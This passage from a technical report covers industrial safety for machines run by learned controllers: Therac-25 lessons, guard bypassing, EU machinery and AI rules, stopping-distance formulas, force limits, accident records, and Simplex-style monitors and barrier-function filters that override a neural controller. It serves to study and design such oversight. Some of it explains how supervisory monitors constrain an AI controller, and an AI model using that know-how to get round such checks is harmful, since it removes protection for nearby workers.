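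Two of the accidents happened in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons within about eight seconds, while the software was still setting the magnets. The software did not register part of the change, so the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The software had no check that compared the two. Both patients died of their overdoses, one within three weeks and the other after five months.

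The Therac-20 contained the same software fault. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped on his machine as often as three times a week when new students were learning to use it. After hearing about Tyler, he traced this to unusual sequences of edits, and each time the independent circuits had kept the beam off.

This is close to a controlled comparison, because two machines had the same fault and only one had an independent safety function against it. It is strong evidence that a backstop can make a dangerous controller error harmless even if nobody knows the error exists. But it concerns a single hazard in a machine that becomes safe as soon as the beam is off. Users also complained of faults that made the Therac-25 deliver 10 to 30 per cent too little radiation, which switching off the beam cannot correct.

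Backstops can let dangerous faults go uncorrected. The Therac-20's circuits reduced a lethal fault to blown fuses, so the fault remained, and AECL reused some of the machine's routines in the Therac-25 without its quality assurance manager knowing about the reuse. A plant that counts demands on its safety function to check the controller's error rate should also find out what caused them. Otherwise the same controller may be used in a machine with a weaker backstop.

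AECL also had chances to restore the separation. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it suspected a faulty microswitch on the turntable, although it could not reproduce the fault. A consultant for the clinic recommended a separate position sensor. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November, as did the clinic's lawyer in January 1986. AECL did not install one at that stage. Instead, it changed the switch logic and the software, and claimed that the machine was now at least five orders of magnitude safer. Partly because of that figure, hospital staff in Yakima, Washington, did not suspect an overdose when a patient developed burns after treatment on a modified machine. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors, yet it put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹.

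A different software fault caused the last overdose, also in Yakima, in January 1987. AECL then announced a separate turntable sensor, a turntable interlock and a circuit that shuts the beam off after one excessive pulse. Ed Miller of the FDA, the American regulator, later wrote that nobody could be certain of having found all the software problems, but he was confident that the new hardware and software safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences. Much the same argument supports using an unverified network behind a light curtain.

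AECL's decision was not unusual, and the practice has continued. In *The Therac-25*, a review written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) found that software still often replaced hardware interlocks in aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants. Where hardware backups remained, software often controlled them.

### Safeguards that people defeat

A plant can also lose the separation after installation. Workers may tape a spare key into a guard switch so that it registers a closed door. *Muting*, which briefly suspends a light curtain to let a bin through, can leave the opening unprotected if a muting sensor sticks or someone props a bin in front of it. Developers also disable safety functions, as Uber did with the factory-fitted emergency braking on the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

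Even short bypasses undo the benefit of reliable hardware. If someone bypasses a function for five minutes in each eight-hour shift, it is unavailable about 1 per cent of the time. This gives a SIL 3 function with a PFD of 0.0005 an effective PFD of about 0.011, which is in the SIL 1 range. With a thousand demands a year spread evenly over the shifts, about ten would come while the function was switched off. The true number may well be higher, because people tend to bypass a guard to work close to the machine.

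Frequent stops give people a reason to override them. Leveson and Turner report that a therapist at one clinic saw an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and that Therac-25 operators could clear many stops by pressing a single key. In Hamilton, the machine paused repeatedly while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose, and the operator kept pressing the key, as was normal practice. The Canadian regulator wanted such faults to force a full reset, but AECL instead cut the number of permitted restarts from five to three. One operator testified that her training had given her the impression that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible. These accounts don't show how often factory workers defeat guards, but they explain why conscientious staff might override a stop.

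They also qualify the earlier conclusion that, with a high-demand safety function, a bad controller mainly costs money, because that cost is a motive for disabling the function. Flehmig and colleagues note that an emergency shutdown during ship fuelling is expensive and disruptive, so they want their forecaster to make such shutdowns rarer. Improving a learned controller until it seldom triggers a stop also protects the backstop, by reducing the motive to disable it.

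Design can also help. Leveson describes newer systems in which operators could turn off alarms without any indication that they were off. Her general principle is that a safe state should be easy to reach and hard to leave. For a light curtain, this could mean muting that ends automatically, a visible lamp while muting is active, and a log that someone outside production reads.

### European machinery law

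Bypassing a guard is also a legal matter for machine builders. The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must consider misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour" and design the machine to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk.

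The Regulation also gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned components out of safety functions. Its Annex I lists product categories that need special assessment. Part A includes safety components that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function, as well as similar systems embedded in a machine. Products in Part A need third-party assessment, according to a summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Presence detectors and safety logic units are in Part B, where manufacturers may assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards (official European standards) that cover all the relevant requirements.

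| Arrangement | Entry in Annex I | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| A network moves the arm; a light curtain and safety controller stop it | Part B for the curtain and the safety controller; none for the network | The manufacturers, if they follow suitable harmonised standards |
| A separately sold camera with a self-evolving network triggers the stop | Part A | A third party |
| The robot's maker builds such a camera system into the robot | Part A, for that system only | A third party |

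The network in the top row falls outside Part A because it only loads castings. Under the Regulation, a safety function must serve a protective measure that eliminates or reduces a risk. If the manufacturer's risk assessment relied on the network to steer around people, that steering would be a safety function. In either case, the manufacturer's general duties still apply, and the risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable from the machine's intended evolution.

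It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before sale. Intertek (2025), a certification company with a commercial interest in a broad reading, argues that it does because training causes the unpredictability that concerns regulators, whether or not learning continues. The rule on intended evolution supports a narrower reading, since it refers to changes over a machine's life after it reaches the market. But the broad reading fits the purpose of the rule better, as a frozen network can be just as hard to verify. A manufacturer who keeps the learned component out of the safety function avoids the question.

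The EU's AI Act has a wider definition. As adopted in 2024, it counts a component as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. A network that moves a heavy arm might qualify under the second test, although its developer could argue that its failure endangers nobody while the curtain works. For products under laws such as the Machinery Regulation, the Act's high-risk rules applied only if the product also needed third-party assessment. A manufacturer that keeps the safety function separate from the network could therefore avoid both sets of rules.

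In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation interact. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, explains that the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write the relevant ones into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. A manufacturer should then need one conformity assessment instead of two, though EUROGIP adds that the practical effect will depend on what the delegated act contains. A separate provision, which Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* dates to the same day, narrows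 what the AI Act treats as a safety component.

### Protection for workers or a brake on better sensing

*AI at work* presents both sides of the argument over these rules. Learned models can recognize objects better than conventional software, so a camera might detect a person whom older sensors would miss. If compulsory outside testing makes such a system too expensive, workers lose that protection. Kindermann likewise worries about having to explain why a plant left out a life-saving AI system. On the other side, an error in such a model could kill someone, and the Commission justified the testing requirement by the lack of experience with safety-related AI.

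An outside assessor has no better method for verifying a class III network than its manufacturer has, which weakens the case for outside assessment. But an outsider can still check the manufacturer's assumptions. AECL's analysis left out programming errors, and its customers later complained that nobody independent had evaluated the software. Leveson and Turner favour independent scrutiny, but they also warn that overly strict standards can hold back progress and that companies may stop thinking about safety once they comply.

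Manufacturers can get some of the benefit of better sensing without putting AI in the safety function. A learned camera system could slow the robot when someone approaches, so that the light curtain trips less often, while the curtain still provides the protection. If the camera system is meant only to avoid interruptions and the risk assessment does not rely on it to reduce risk, there is a good argument that it falls outside Part A. However, the manufacturer could not then use it to justify removing the fence or moving the curtain closer, and the camera is often worth buying only if those changes are possible.

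The extra burden need not be permanent. The criteria for putting a category in Part A include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertain risk assessment methods, and the Commission can move a category to Part B as standards and methods improve.

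## Detecting people and stopping machines in a factory

A separate safety function helps only if it detects a person and stops the machine before they make contact. For a fenced robot arm, this requires a few ordinary devices and a calculation of how far somebody can walk while the arm is stopping. When people and robots share a floor, the calculation is longer and the protection covers less.

### The protective stop

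A *protective stop* is a stop that a safety function triggers to protect people. It starts with a sensor. At a gate in the fence, this is usually an *interlocked guard*, a door with a switch that opens a circuit when the door opens. At an opening without a door, a light curtain detects anything that breaks its beams. A *laser scanner* sweeps a beam over the floor at about shin height and times the reflections to detect anything inside a zone that an engineer has drawn. These devices respond to an open door, a broken beam or an object in the zone, so they don't have to recognize a person.

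The signal goes to the safety controller. DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes the usual design, in which two processors handle the signal separately and compare their results, so that no single fault disables the stop. The guide explains that a robot needs the safety controller because the program that runs the production task, though written entirely by engineers, normally doesn't meet the requirements for safety functions. Factories were using backstops for robot programs long before anyone replaced those programs with neural networks.

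The safety controller then removes torque from the motors, either by opening contactors or by preventing the drive electronics from producing the currents that turn the motors. Springs close the brakes once the current holding them open stops.

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop:

- *Stop category 0* cuts the power at once and leaves the brakes to bring the arm to rest.
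- *Stop category 1* keeps the motors powered so that they can slow the arm in a controlled way, and cuts the power when it stands still.
- *Stop category 2* also slows the arm under power but leaves the power on afterwards, so that the motors hold the arm in position and work can resume quickly.

A category 0 stop suits a bolted-down arm, but not a machine that falls over without power. This kind of stop depends heavily on the brakes, and DGUV lists brake temperature, wear and dirt among the factors that affect it. In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the arm to a halt, and the brakes only hold it afterwards.

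In category 1 and 2 stops, the drives or the safety controller must command the slowing down, with no input from the learned controller, because the motors still have power while the arm slows. After a category 2 stop the motors stay powered, so the learned controller could set the arm moving again. Only a further safety function, *monitored standstill*, protects against this, by cutting the power if the arm moves.

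### How far away the sensor has to be

ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between a sensor and the hazard. With slightly simplified symbols, the general formula in the current edition, from 2024, is

*S* = *K*·*T* + *D* + *Z*

*K* is the speed at which a person approaches, and *T* is the total time from detection to standstill. *D* is how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor before being detected. *Z* is an allowance for other factors, such as measurement errors and brake wear.

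Suppose the light curtain at a robot cell takes 0.02 seconds to respond, the safety controller 0.03, the contactors 0.05 and the braking 0.3, a total of 0.4 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.64 metres in that time, so the curtain must be at least that far from the nearest point the robot arm can reach, plus an allowance for how far a person can reach through the curtain before it detects them. For a curtain with closely spaced beams, the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 set this allowance at eight times the amount by which the curtain's resolution exceeds 14 millimetres. By that rule, a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres thick needs another 128 millimetres, for a total of about 0.77 metres.

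This calculation uses no property of the learned controller, not even its error rate. However, *T* has to be the worst case, because the network may set the arm's speed, load and extension, which all affect braking time. Robot makers publish stopping times for the maximum of all three, but DGUV warns that these are only standard values, which somebody has to confirm on the real installation. If worn brakes add 0.15 seconds to *T*, the curtain has to move back by 0.24 metres.

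Newer robots offer another solution when a network learns to drive the arm faster but the light curtain is still at the old distance. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition adds several safety functions, including limits on stopping time and stopping distance. These limits prevent any motion that the arm could not stop within the set time or distance, whatever the network commands.

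The calculation also assumes that the person is not running. Someone running at 3 metres a second would cover the 0.77 metres in about a quarter of a second and reach the arm while it was still braking. Factories mostly deal with this through rules and layout, because a curtain placed far enough from the arm to protect runners would take up far more floor space.

### Speed and separation monitoring

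A curtain stops the arm completely each time someone crosses a fixed line, which is impractical if people work next to the robot all day. *Speed and separation monitoring* uses a distance that changes with the robot's speed. The safety function measures how close the nearest person is and slows the arm so that it can always stop before contact. The required distance is a sum:

*S* = *H* + *R* + *B* + *C* + *Z*

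*H* is how far the person walks before the robot stops, *R* is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and *B* is how far it travels while braking. *C* allows for the person reaching past the sensor, and *Z* allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 introduced this calculation for shared workspaces in 2016, and it is now in a binding annex of ISO 10218.

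Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the corresponding speed limit for a robot that brakes at a constant rate. Solving their equation for the distance, with all allowances combined in *C*, gives

*S* = *K*(*r* + *v*/*a*) + *v*·*r* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *C*

where *v* is the robot's speed towards the person, *r* its reaction time and *a* its deceleration. The first term is *H*, the second *R* and the third *B*. In their experiments *K* was 1.6 metres a second, *r* 0.15 seconds, *a* 2.5 metres per second squared and *C* 0.25 metres, which leads to these distances:

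| Robot speed (m/s) | Person's path (m) | Robot's path (m) | Allowance (m) | Required distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.48 |
| 2.0 | 1.52 | 1.10 | 0.25 | 2.87 |

Whenever the robot moves, the person's path makes up the largest part of the required separation distance, because the calculation assumes that the person keeps walking straight at the arm until it stops. Few people do this, so the robot spends much of its time slowing down for collisions that would not happen. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds of a pick-and-place task with recorded human movements. Under the standard rule, the robot averaged 15 per cent of its planned speed and finished 41 laps. A second controller predicted the person's path from measured acceleration and could move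 the robot off its planned path to keep it away from the person. The robot then finished 994 laps but strayed far from its planned path, and in a real factory it could hit fixed equipment.

A learned controller might achieve part of this gain by planning its movements around people, while a conventional safety function still slowed the arm whenever someone came within the standard distance. A bad plan would then only cause more slowing and stopping.

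### Power and force limiting

Some tasks require contact with a person, or make it too likely to rule out. *Power and force limiting* permits contact but restricts how hard the robot can press or strike. *Quasi-static contact* clamps a body part against something fixed, while *transient contact* is an impact from which the body part can recoil. ISO/TS 15066 had limits for 29 body regions, derived from pain thresholds, and Hartmann and colleagues found the same values in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. For the chest and for the hands and fingers, the clamping limit is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and the impact limit is twice as high. For the face, the clamping limit is 65 newtons, with no higher allowance for impacts. Pressure has separate limits because a narrow edge can injure at a force that would be harmless if spread over a padded surface.

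The 2016 specification also converts the force limit into a speed limit for impacts. It treats the body part as a mass on a spring and assumes that the spring absorbs the energy of the collision:

*v* = *F*/√(*μk*), with 1/*μ* = 1/*m*₁ + 1/*m*₂

*F* is the permitted force, *k* the stiffness of the body part and *m*₁ its effective mass. The robot's effective mass, *m*₂, is its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. For the chest, the specification uses a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 40 kilograms. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a load of 5 kilograms may hit the chest at up to 0.54 metres a second. With a load of 15 kilograms, the limit drops to 0.45 metres a second.

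Unlike the distance to a light curtain, this limit depends on what the robot is holding, which a learned controller may decide. If the robot picks up a heavier object than the engineers assumed, the speed they calculated for the lighter load becomes too high. If it picks up a screwdriver, the force may stay within its limit while the pressure at the tip far exceeds the pressure limit. Power and force limiting can therefore work as a backstop only when something other than the controller restricts what the gripper can hold. One way is to leave only light, blunt objects within reach.

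### What changed in 2025

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required PL d or SIL 2 for the safety functions of all robots. The new edition divides robots into two classes. A robot is in Class I if its arm weighs no more than 10 kilograms, exerts no more than 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres a second. Its safety functions need only PL b or SIL 1, which permits up to ten times the failure rate of PL d. All other robots are in Class II and still need PL d or SIL 2. The lower grade is reasonable for the force involved, since 50 newtons is below even the limit for the face, but a small robot can still injure someone if it is holding a blade. The part of the standard for *integrators*, the companies that build robots into production lines, also has a binding table of minimum grades for individual safety functions.

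The term "collaborative robot" no longer appears in the standard. Hartmann and colleagues explain that only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece, program and surroundings, can be collaborative. This fits the screwdriver example, in which the same arm is safe with one object and dangerous with another. An integrator who relies on force limits must now measure the forces and pressures of contact, and must tell the user the masses and contact areas assumed in the calculation. Hartmann and colleagues expect this to raise engineering costs, and they expect fences or separation monitoring to remain the better choice for many fast applications.

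New software rules matter for robots with networked AI controllers. They require checksums and protection against unauthorized changes for safety settings such as speed limits, and they require both manufacturers and integrators to assess cyber threats.

The new edition explicitly excludes medical robots, household robots, and service robots that interact with the public. In 2015 DGUV noted that designers could apply the industrial requirements to robots that had no standard of their own. Designers can still use the formulas, but they have to show that the assumptions hold, for instance that the people nearby are trained adults.

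### Arms driven by vision-language-action models

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the red parts in the tray", into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that factories have to run these models inside certified safety mechanisms rather than as unconstrained controllers. In its examples, the model misreads an instruction, detects an object that is not there or produces an unexpected movement, and the robot arm enters an operator's workspace. All of these errors lead to the same hazardous event, an arm moving where a person is, and the safety functions described above cover that event.

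They do much less about errors that cause harm in other ways.

| Error | Fenced cell with a protective stop | Shared space with force limits |
|---|---|---|
| The arm moves towards a person | The arm stops before contact | Contact stays within the limits |
| The gripper drops or throws its load | Bounded only if the fence can hold the load | Not bounded |
| The gripper picks up a knife or a hot part | Bounded while people stay outside | Force is bounded, but cuts and burns are not |
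| The arm pours the wrong chemical into a tank | Not bounded | Not bounded |

A protective stop can make a dropped load more likely, because the jolt may shake loose a casting that the network has gripped badly. In the chemical example, the arm may have finished moving before the reaction starts, and fumes pass through a light curtain. The plant needs other measures for this hazard, such as a gas detector that starts the ventilation, or bottle fittings that only match the right tank.

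Engineers can read an ordinary robot program to see which bottle the arm will pick up and when. An arm controlled by a vision-language-action model may pick up any bottle it can reach, and may do so because of a badly worded instruction. The list of hazards therefore grows with every object left in the cell. A new object can reduce the coverage *c* in the harm formula even if the network and the safety function stay the same.

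There is little reason to expect the models to make up for this themselves. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 general-purpose robot models, many of them vision-language-action models, against 149 criteria for industrial use. The highest-scoring model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, met about 12 per cent of the criteria. Only 3.4 per cent of the models met any of the safety and compliance criteria, and 4.9 per cent met any of those for real-time performance. Even among the 50 highest-scoring models, 78 per cent met no safety criterion.

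These figures are rough. A language model scored the criteria from the published papers. On three papers that an expert also scored, it missed 7 of the 31 criteria the expert considered met, so the true scores may be somewhat higher. A model can also fail a criterion only because its developers did not test or report the property, which is common in academic work. Two of the three researchers work at Siemens, which sells conventional factory automation. Still, the best model meets about one criterion in eight, so a moderate scoring error would not change the result much.

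The low safety scores don't prevent a plant from using a model in a fenced cell, but they matter a great deal if the plant relies on the model to choose the right chemical or to avoid handing someone a knife blade-first. The weak results for real-time performance also suggest that a model will react slowly to people and so cause many stops.

### What the accident records show

From 2005 to 2012, German insurers recorded 138 to 377 reportable accidents a year involving robots and similar automatic machines, according to DGUV. Of these, 3 to 15 a year were serious enough for the victim or the family to receive benefits. Accidents tended to fall over the period, while the number of installed robots grew from 126,000 to about 162,000. The causes included failed components, falls and bypassed safeguards, so the counts do not measure how well protective stops work.

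Deaths are much rarer. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Larry Layne (2023) found 41 over 26 years in the American census of fatal work injuries. Stationary robots accounted for 83 per cent of them. In 78 per cent, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim, often during maintenance.

A light curtain protects people outside the fence, but as the maintenance cases show, technicians have to work inside it, sometimes while the robot is moving. Robots have a manual mode for this work, which DGUV describes in detail. The arm moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second, and only while the technician holds an *enabling switch* in its middle position. Letting go of the switch or clenching it in panic stops the arm. For tests at full speed, the technician needs a protected position, with at least half a metre between the fence and the robot.

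Learned controllers may make this gap worse. To find out why a robot controlled by a network keeps dropping castings, an engineer will want to watch it up close at normal speed. The manual modes allow some of this, but they are slow and tiring to use, so an obvious shortcut is to run the robot in automatic mode with someone inside.

In November 2023, a robot in South Korea killed a man when these safeguards did not stop it. The news agency Yonhap reported that the man, a robotics company employee in his forties, was checking the robot's sensor at a vegetable distribution centre before a test run. The robot, which was used to lift boxes of peppers onto pallets, apparently mistook him for a box, gripped him and pressed him against the conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest.

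Whatever the robot's perception got wrong, the arm had power and could move by itself while a man stood within its reach. An interlocked gate would have cut the power when he entered, and a padlock on the main switch would have kept it off during the inspection. If he needed the arm to move, manual mode would have kept it slow and given him a switch to stop it. None of these safeguards requires the robot to tell a person from a box, but each was missing, bypassed or not in use at that moment, and the early press reports do not establish which.

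These records provide little direct evidence about learned controllers, since almost all the robots in them ran conventional programs. We also can't calculate a risk per hour of work from the 41 deaths without a count of the people exposed. The records do suggest that a plant introducing a learned controller should look first at what happens when people go inside the fence.

### Learned cameras inside the safety function

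Light curtains and scanners cannot detect a person behind a wall or a stack of pallets. Ceiling cameras often can, and they can be used in conventional safety functions. Parma and colleagues credit a 2022 specification, IEC TS 61496-4-3, with bringing certified systems for tracking people to the market. The specification covers stereo cameras, which can calculate distances geometrically, without machine learning.

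The chip maker NVIDIA is promoting a more ambitious approach. In June 2026 it launched Halos for Robotics, a set of computing hardware and safety software. One part sends images from cameras around the building to AI software that can change a robot's behaviour. Quartz (2026) gave the example of a self-driving forklift that adjusts its speed to what is happening beyond a blind corner.

NVIDIA's *Robot Safety* describes a forklift that loads trailers. Fixed cameras form a virtual fence around the trailer and the loading dock, and the forklift runs at full speed as long as they detect nobody inside it. When they detect someone, the system slows or stops the forklift. If the plant relies on the cameras for this, the learned component is part of the safety function, and the forklift keeps running at full speed if the cameras miss a person. Such a system probably needs third-party assessment under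 Part A of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I, at least on the broad reading of "self-evolving".

NVIDIA claims fewer safety incidents, fewer false stops (stops with no hazard present) and higher throughput, but gives no missed-detection rate or performance level for the forklift system to support these claims. NVIDIA also says that the testing company TÜV Rheinland successfully inspected the forklift's "safety concept". A concept inspection normally examines the planned design and comes before certification of a finished product.

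ANAB, the accreditation board of the American standards institute ANSI, accredited the laboratory in which NVIDIA inspects robotic AI systems. In Tech Briefs' *NVIDIA Announces Industry's First Full-Stack Safety System for Physical AI*, ANSI's president, Laurie Locascio, says the accreditation confirms the laboratory's competence and impartiality. It covers the laboratory, not any camera system. According to Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026), the laboratory helps NVIDIA's partners prepare for certification by outside companies such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions, so the decisive assessment of each product is still to come. Because the laboratory belongs to NVIDIA, it also has an interest in the result, even if its procedures are sound.

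A warehouse can test such cameras at lower risk by keeping a laser scanner on the forklift, with a detection zone long enough for the forklift to stop from full speed. If the cameras miss somebody, the scanner triggers an ordinary protective stop, and the log records the miss. This does not work at blind corners, because the scanner cannot detect a person behind the wall. Until an assessor has certified the cameras, the forklift has to approach those corners no faster than the scanner alone would justify.

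## Limiting what the learned controller may command

A protective stop works for a forklift because a stationary forklift is harmless. Many processes have no harmless stopped state, or are expensive to stop. If a safety function switches off the cooling in a data centre, the servers overheat. A distillation column may need many hours after a shutdown before it makes usable product again, and an aircraft has to keep flying. In these cases engineers can leave the machine running and restrict what the learned controller may command. A *supervision function* is a conventional monitor that blocks, corrects or replaces commands that would take the machine outside set limits. It is the most natural way to provide the "behaviour control" that TR 5469 requires at usage level D.

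The simplest supervision functions apply fixed limits. More complex ones switch to a backup controller or correct each command as little as possible. These leave the learned controller more freedom but depend on more accurate knowledge of the machine.

### Fixed limits and interlocks

A fixed limit sets a permitted range for a command, such as a valve opening between 20 and 60 per cent, and the supervision function replaces anything outside the range with the nearest permitted value. An interlock blocks a command until some condition holds. Neither method is specific to AI. For example, after major surgery, a patient can press a button on an infusion pump to get more morphine. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) treats the patient as a component that nobody can verify, operating a device that must still be safe. Such pumps cap the dose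 and enforce a waiting time, so the amount delivered stays within limits however often the patient presses the button.

TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) describes the same pattern, sometimes called a *safety cage*, in which a non-AI limiter constrains an AI system's output. Its clause on supervision warns that simple limits can be so tight that the learned controller's behaviour mimics the limiter, which would make the learned controller pointless.

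It also warns that limits of this kind rarely suit machines whose state takes time to respond to a command. For example, a cart might roll down an aisle towards a wall at up to 2 metres a second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second squared and a monitor that checks it every 0.1 seconds. A fixed speed limit would make a collision gentler but could not prevent one. A fixed stop line at least 1.2 metres from the wall would prevent one, since the cart needs 1 metre to brake from top speed and may cover another 0.2 metres before the monitor reacts. But the line would also halt a cart moving at 0.2 metres a second, which needs only 3 centimetres to stop, so the cart could never get close enough to the wall to unload there.

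One remedy is to use several limits. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, where a neural network steered a small wheeled rover along a 20-metre laboratory corridor with two turns. A laser scanner measured the distance to walls and obstacles. The supervision function capped the speed at 1.5 metres a second in the outermost of three zones and at 1 metre a second in the middle one. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop.

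The researchers drove the rover straight at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres a second, and the zones stopped it in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command came within one 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated a cyberattack by doubling the network's output. The rover still completed the course, but the zones cut its speed in the turns and briefly on the straight. In an ordinary run the caps did not slow the rover, because the network never commanded more than 1 metre a second.

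Protection at the sides was weaker. The researchers kept the side zones small because the corridor was only about 2 metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. They justified this by the network's output limit of 1 metre a second. A backstop should not depend on a limit within the learned controller, and the simulated attack removed this one. The rover avoided a collision during the attack, but this was tested in only one run.

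### The Simplex architecture

A supervision function can let the learned controller issue any command as long as a simpler controller could still recover the machine, instead of setting limits by zone. Lui Sha and his colleagues developed this arrangement, called the *Simplex architecture*, in the 1990s for conventional software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never adopted a proven process improvement because the technician who wrote the control programs had left and the last attempt to change them had halted production. Simplex was meant to let such a factory try new software during operation, with the old software ready to take over.

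Sha and colleagues ran two different controllers and judged them by the state of the plant. Having three copies of a program vote on each output would not have helped, because if one copy is upgraded, the other two outvote it, and if two are upgraded, a fault in the new version wins the vote. They sorted the plant's states into *operational* states, which normal work requires, *mishap* states, which involve damage or injury, and *hazardous* states in between. The safety margin is the distance from the operational states to the nearest mishap state.

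With a learned controller, each control cycle goes as follows:

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the machine would reach by following this command for one cycle.
3. The monitor checks whether that state lies in the *recoverable set*, which contains the states from which the backup controller can keep the machine safe.
4. If it does, the machine carries out the command. If it does not, the monitor discards the command and puts the backup controller in charge.
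5. The backup controller stays in charge until the machine is well inside the recoverable set, and the monitor then hands control back.

In Sha's account, the monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others. Wasteful or pointless commands therefore get through, and the guarantee covers only safety. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the result as a system that keeps the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

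The recoverable set depends on the machine and the backup controller, not on the network, so it stays valid when developers retrain the network. Engineers can seldom calculate the set exactly, so they have to use an estimate that errs on the small side. If the estimate is much too small, the backup takes over unnecessarily. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, note that existing methods for designing backup controllers guarantee that the machine will recover eventually, but not by a deadline. Their method sets a deadline and looks for the controller with the largest set of states from which the machine can recover in time.

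Airliners have used a similar arrangement for decades. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions where the secondary one could fly it. Simplex remains a standard proposal for newer AI. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, use it as the runtime layer in their plan for vehicles and robots that contain large language and vision models.

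### The switching rule for a cart

For the cart in the aisle, the backup controller is full braking. Let *d* be the gap to the wall, *v* the highest speed the cart could reach during the current cycle, *b* the braking deceleration and *T* the length of a cycle. The cart needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop, so it can still be saved whenever this distance is no greater than *d*. The monitor acts only once per cycle and has to allow for the distance that the cart covers before the next check. It leaves the learned controller in charge as long as

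*v*²/(2*b*) + *v*·*T* ≤ *d*

At 2 metres a second, the left side is 1.2 metres. Suppose the cart is 1.35 metres from the wall at one check. The condition holds, so the network keeps control for another cycle and, in the worst case, continues at full speed. At the next check the gap is 1.15 metres and the condition fails. The brakes come on, and the cart stops after 1 metre, 15 centimetres from the wall. If the monitor had waited one more cycle, the gap would have been 0.95 metres, and the cart would have hit the wall at about 0.4 metres a second.

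At 1 metre a second the cart may come within 0.35 metres before the brakes take over, and at 0.2 metres a second within 3 centimetres, so it can now unload at the wall. A network that always brakes in good time will never trigger it. (Safe-distance rules for automated cars extend this calculation to two moving vehicles, and some researchers apply Simplex to perception instead of control.)

### Filters that correct each command

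Simplex hands the machine over completely, even if a small correction would have been enough. A *safety filter* instead looks for the permitted command closest to the one the learned controller proposed. Most filters use a *control barrier function*, a formula that turns the state of the machine into a single number, *h*. This number is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter accepts only commands that satisfy

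d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The margin *h* may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not shrink at all. A machine that starts inside the safe set therefore stays there. Adhikary and Dey state the same condition with the sign reversed, so that negative values are safe.

For the cart, a suitable barrier function is the gap left over after braking, *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). If *u* is the commanded acceleration towards the wall, *d* shrinks at the rate *v*, and *v* changes at the rate *u*. The margin then changes at the rate −*v* − *vu*/*b*. Putting this into the condition and solving for *u* gives

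*u* ≤ *αbh*/*v* − *b*

When *h* is zero, the right side is −*b*, which means full braking. When *h* is large, the limit exceeds what the motor can produce, so the filter has no effect. The choice of *α* determines the limit between these extremes. The table gives the minimum braking the filter requires when a cart reaches each distance at 2 metres a second.

| Gap to the wall (m) | Margin *h* (m) | Braking at *α* = 1 per second (m/s²) | Braking at *α* = 5 per second (m/s²) |
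|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
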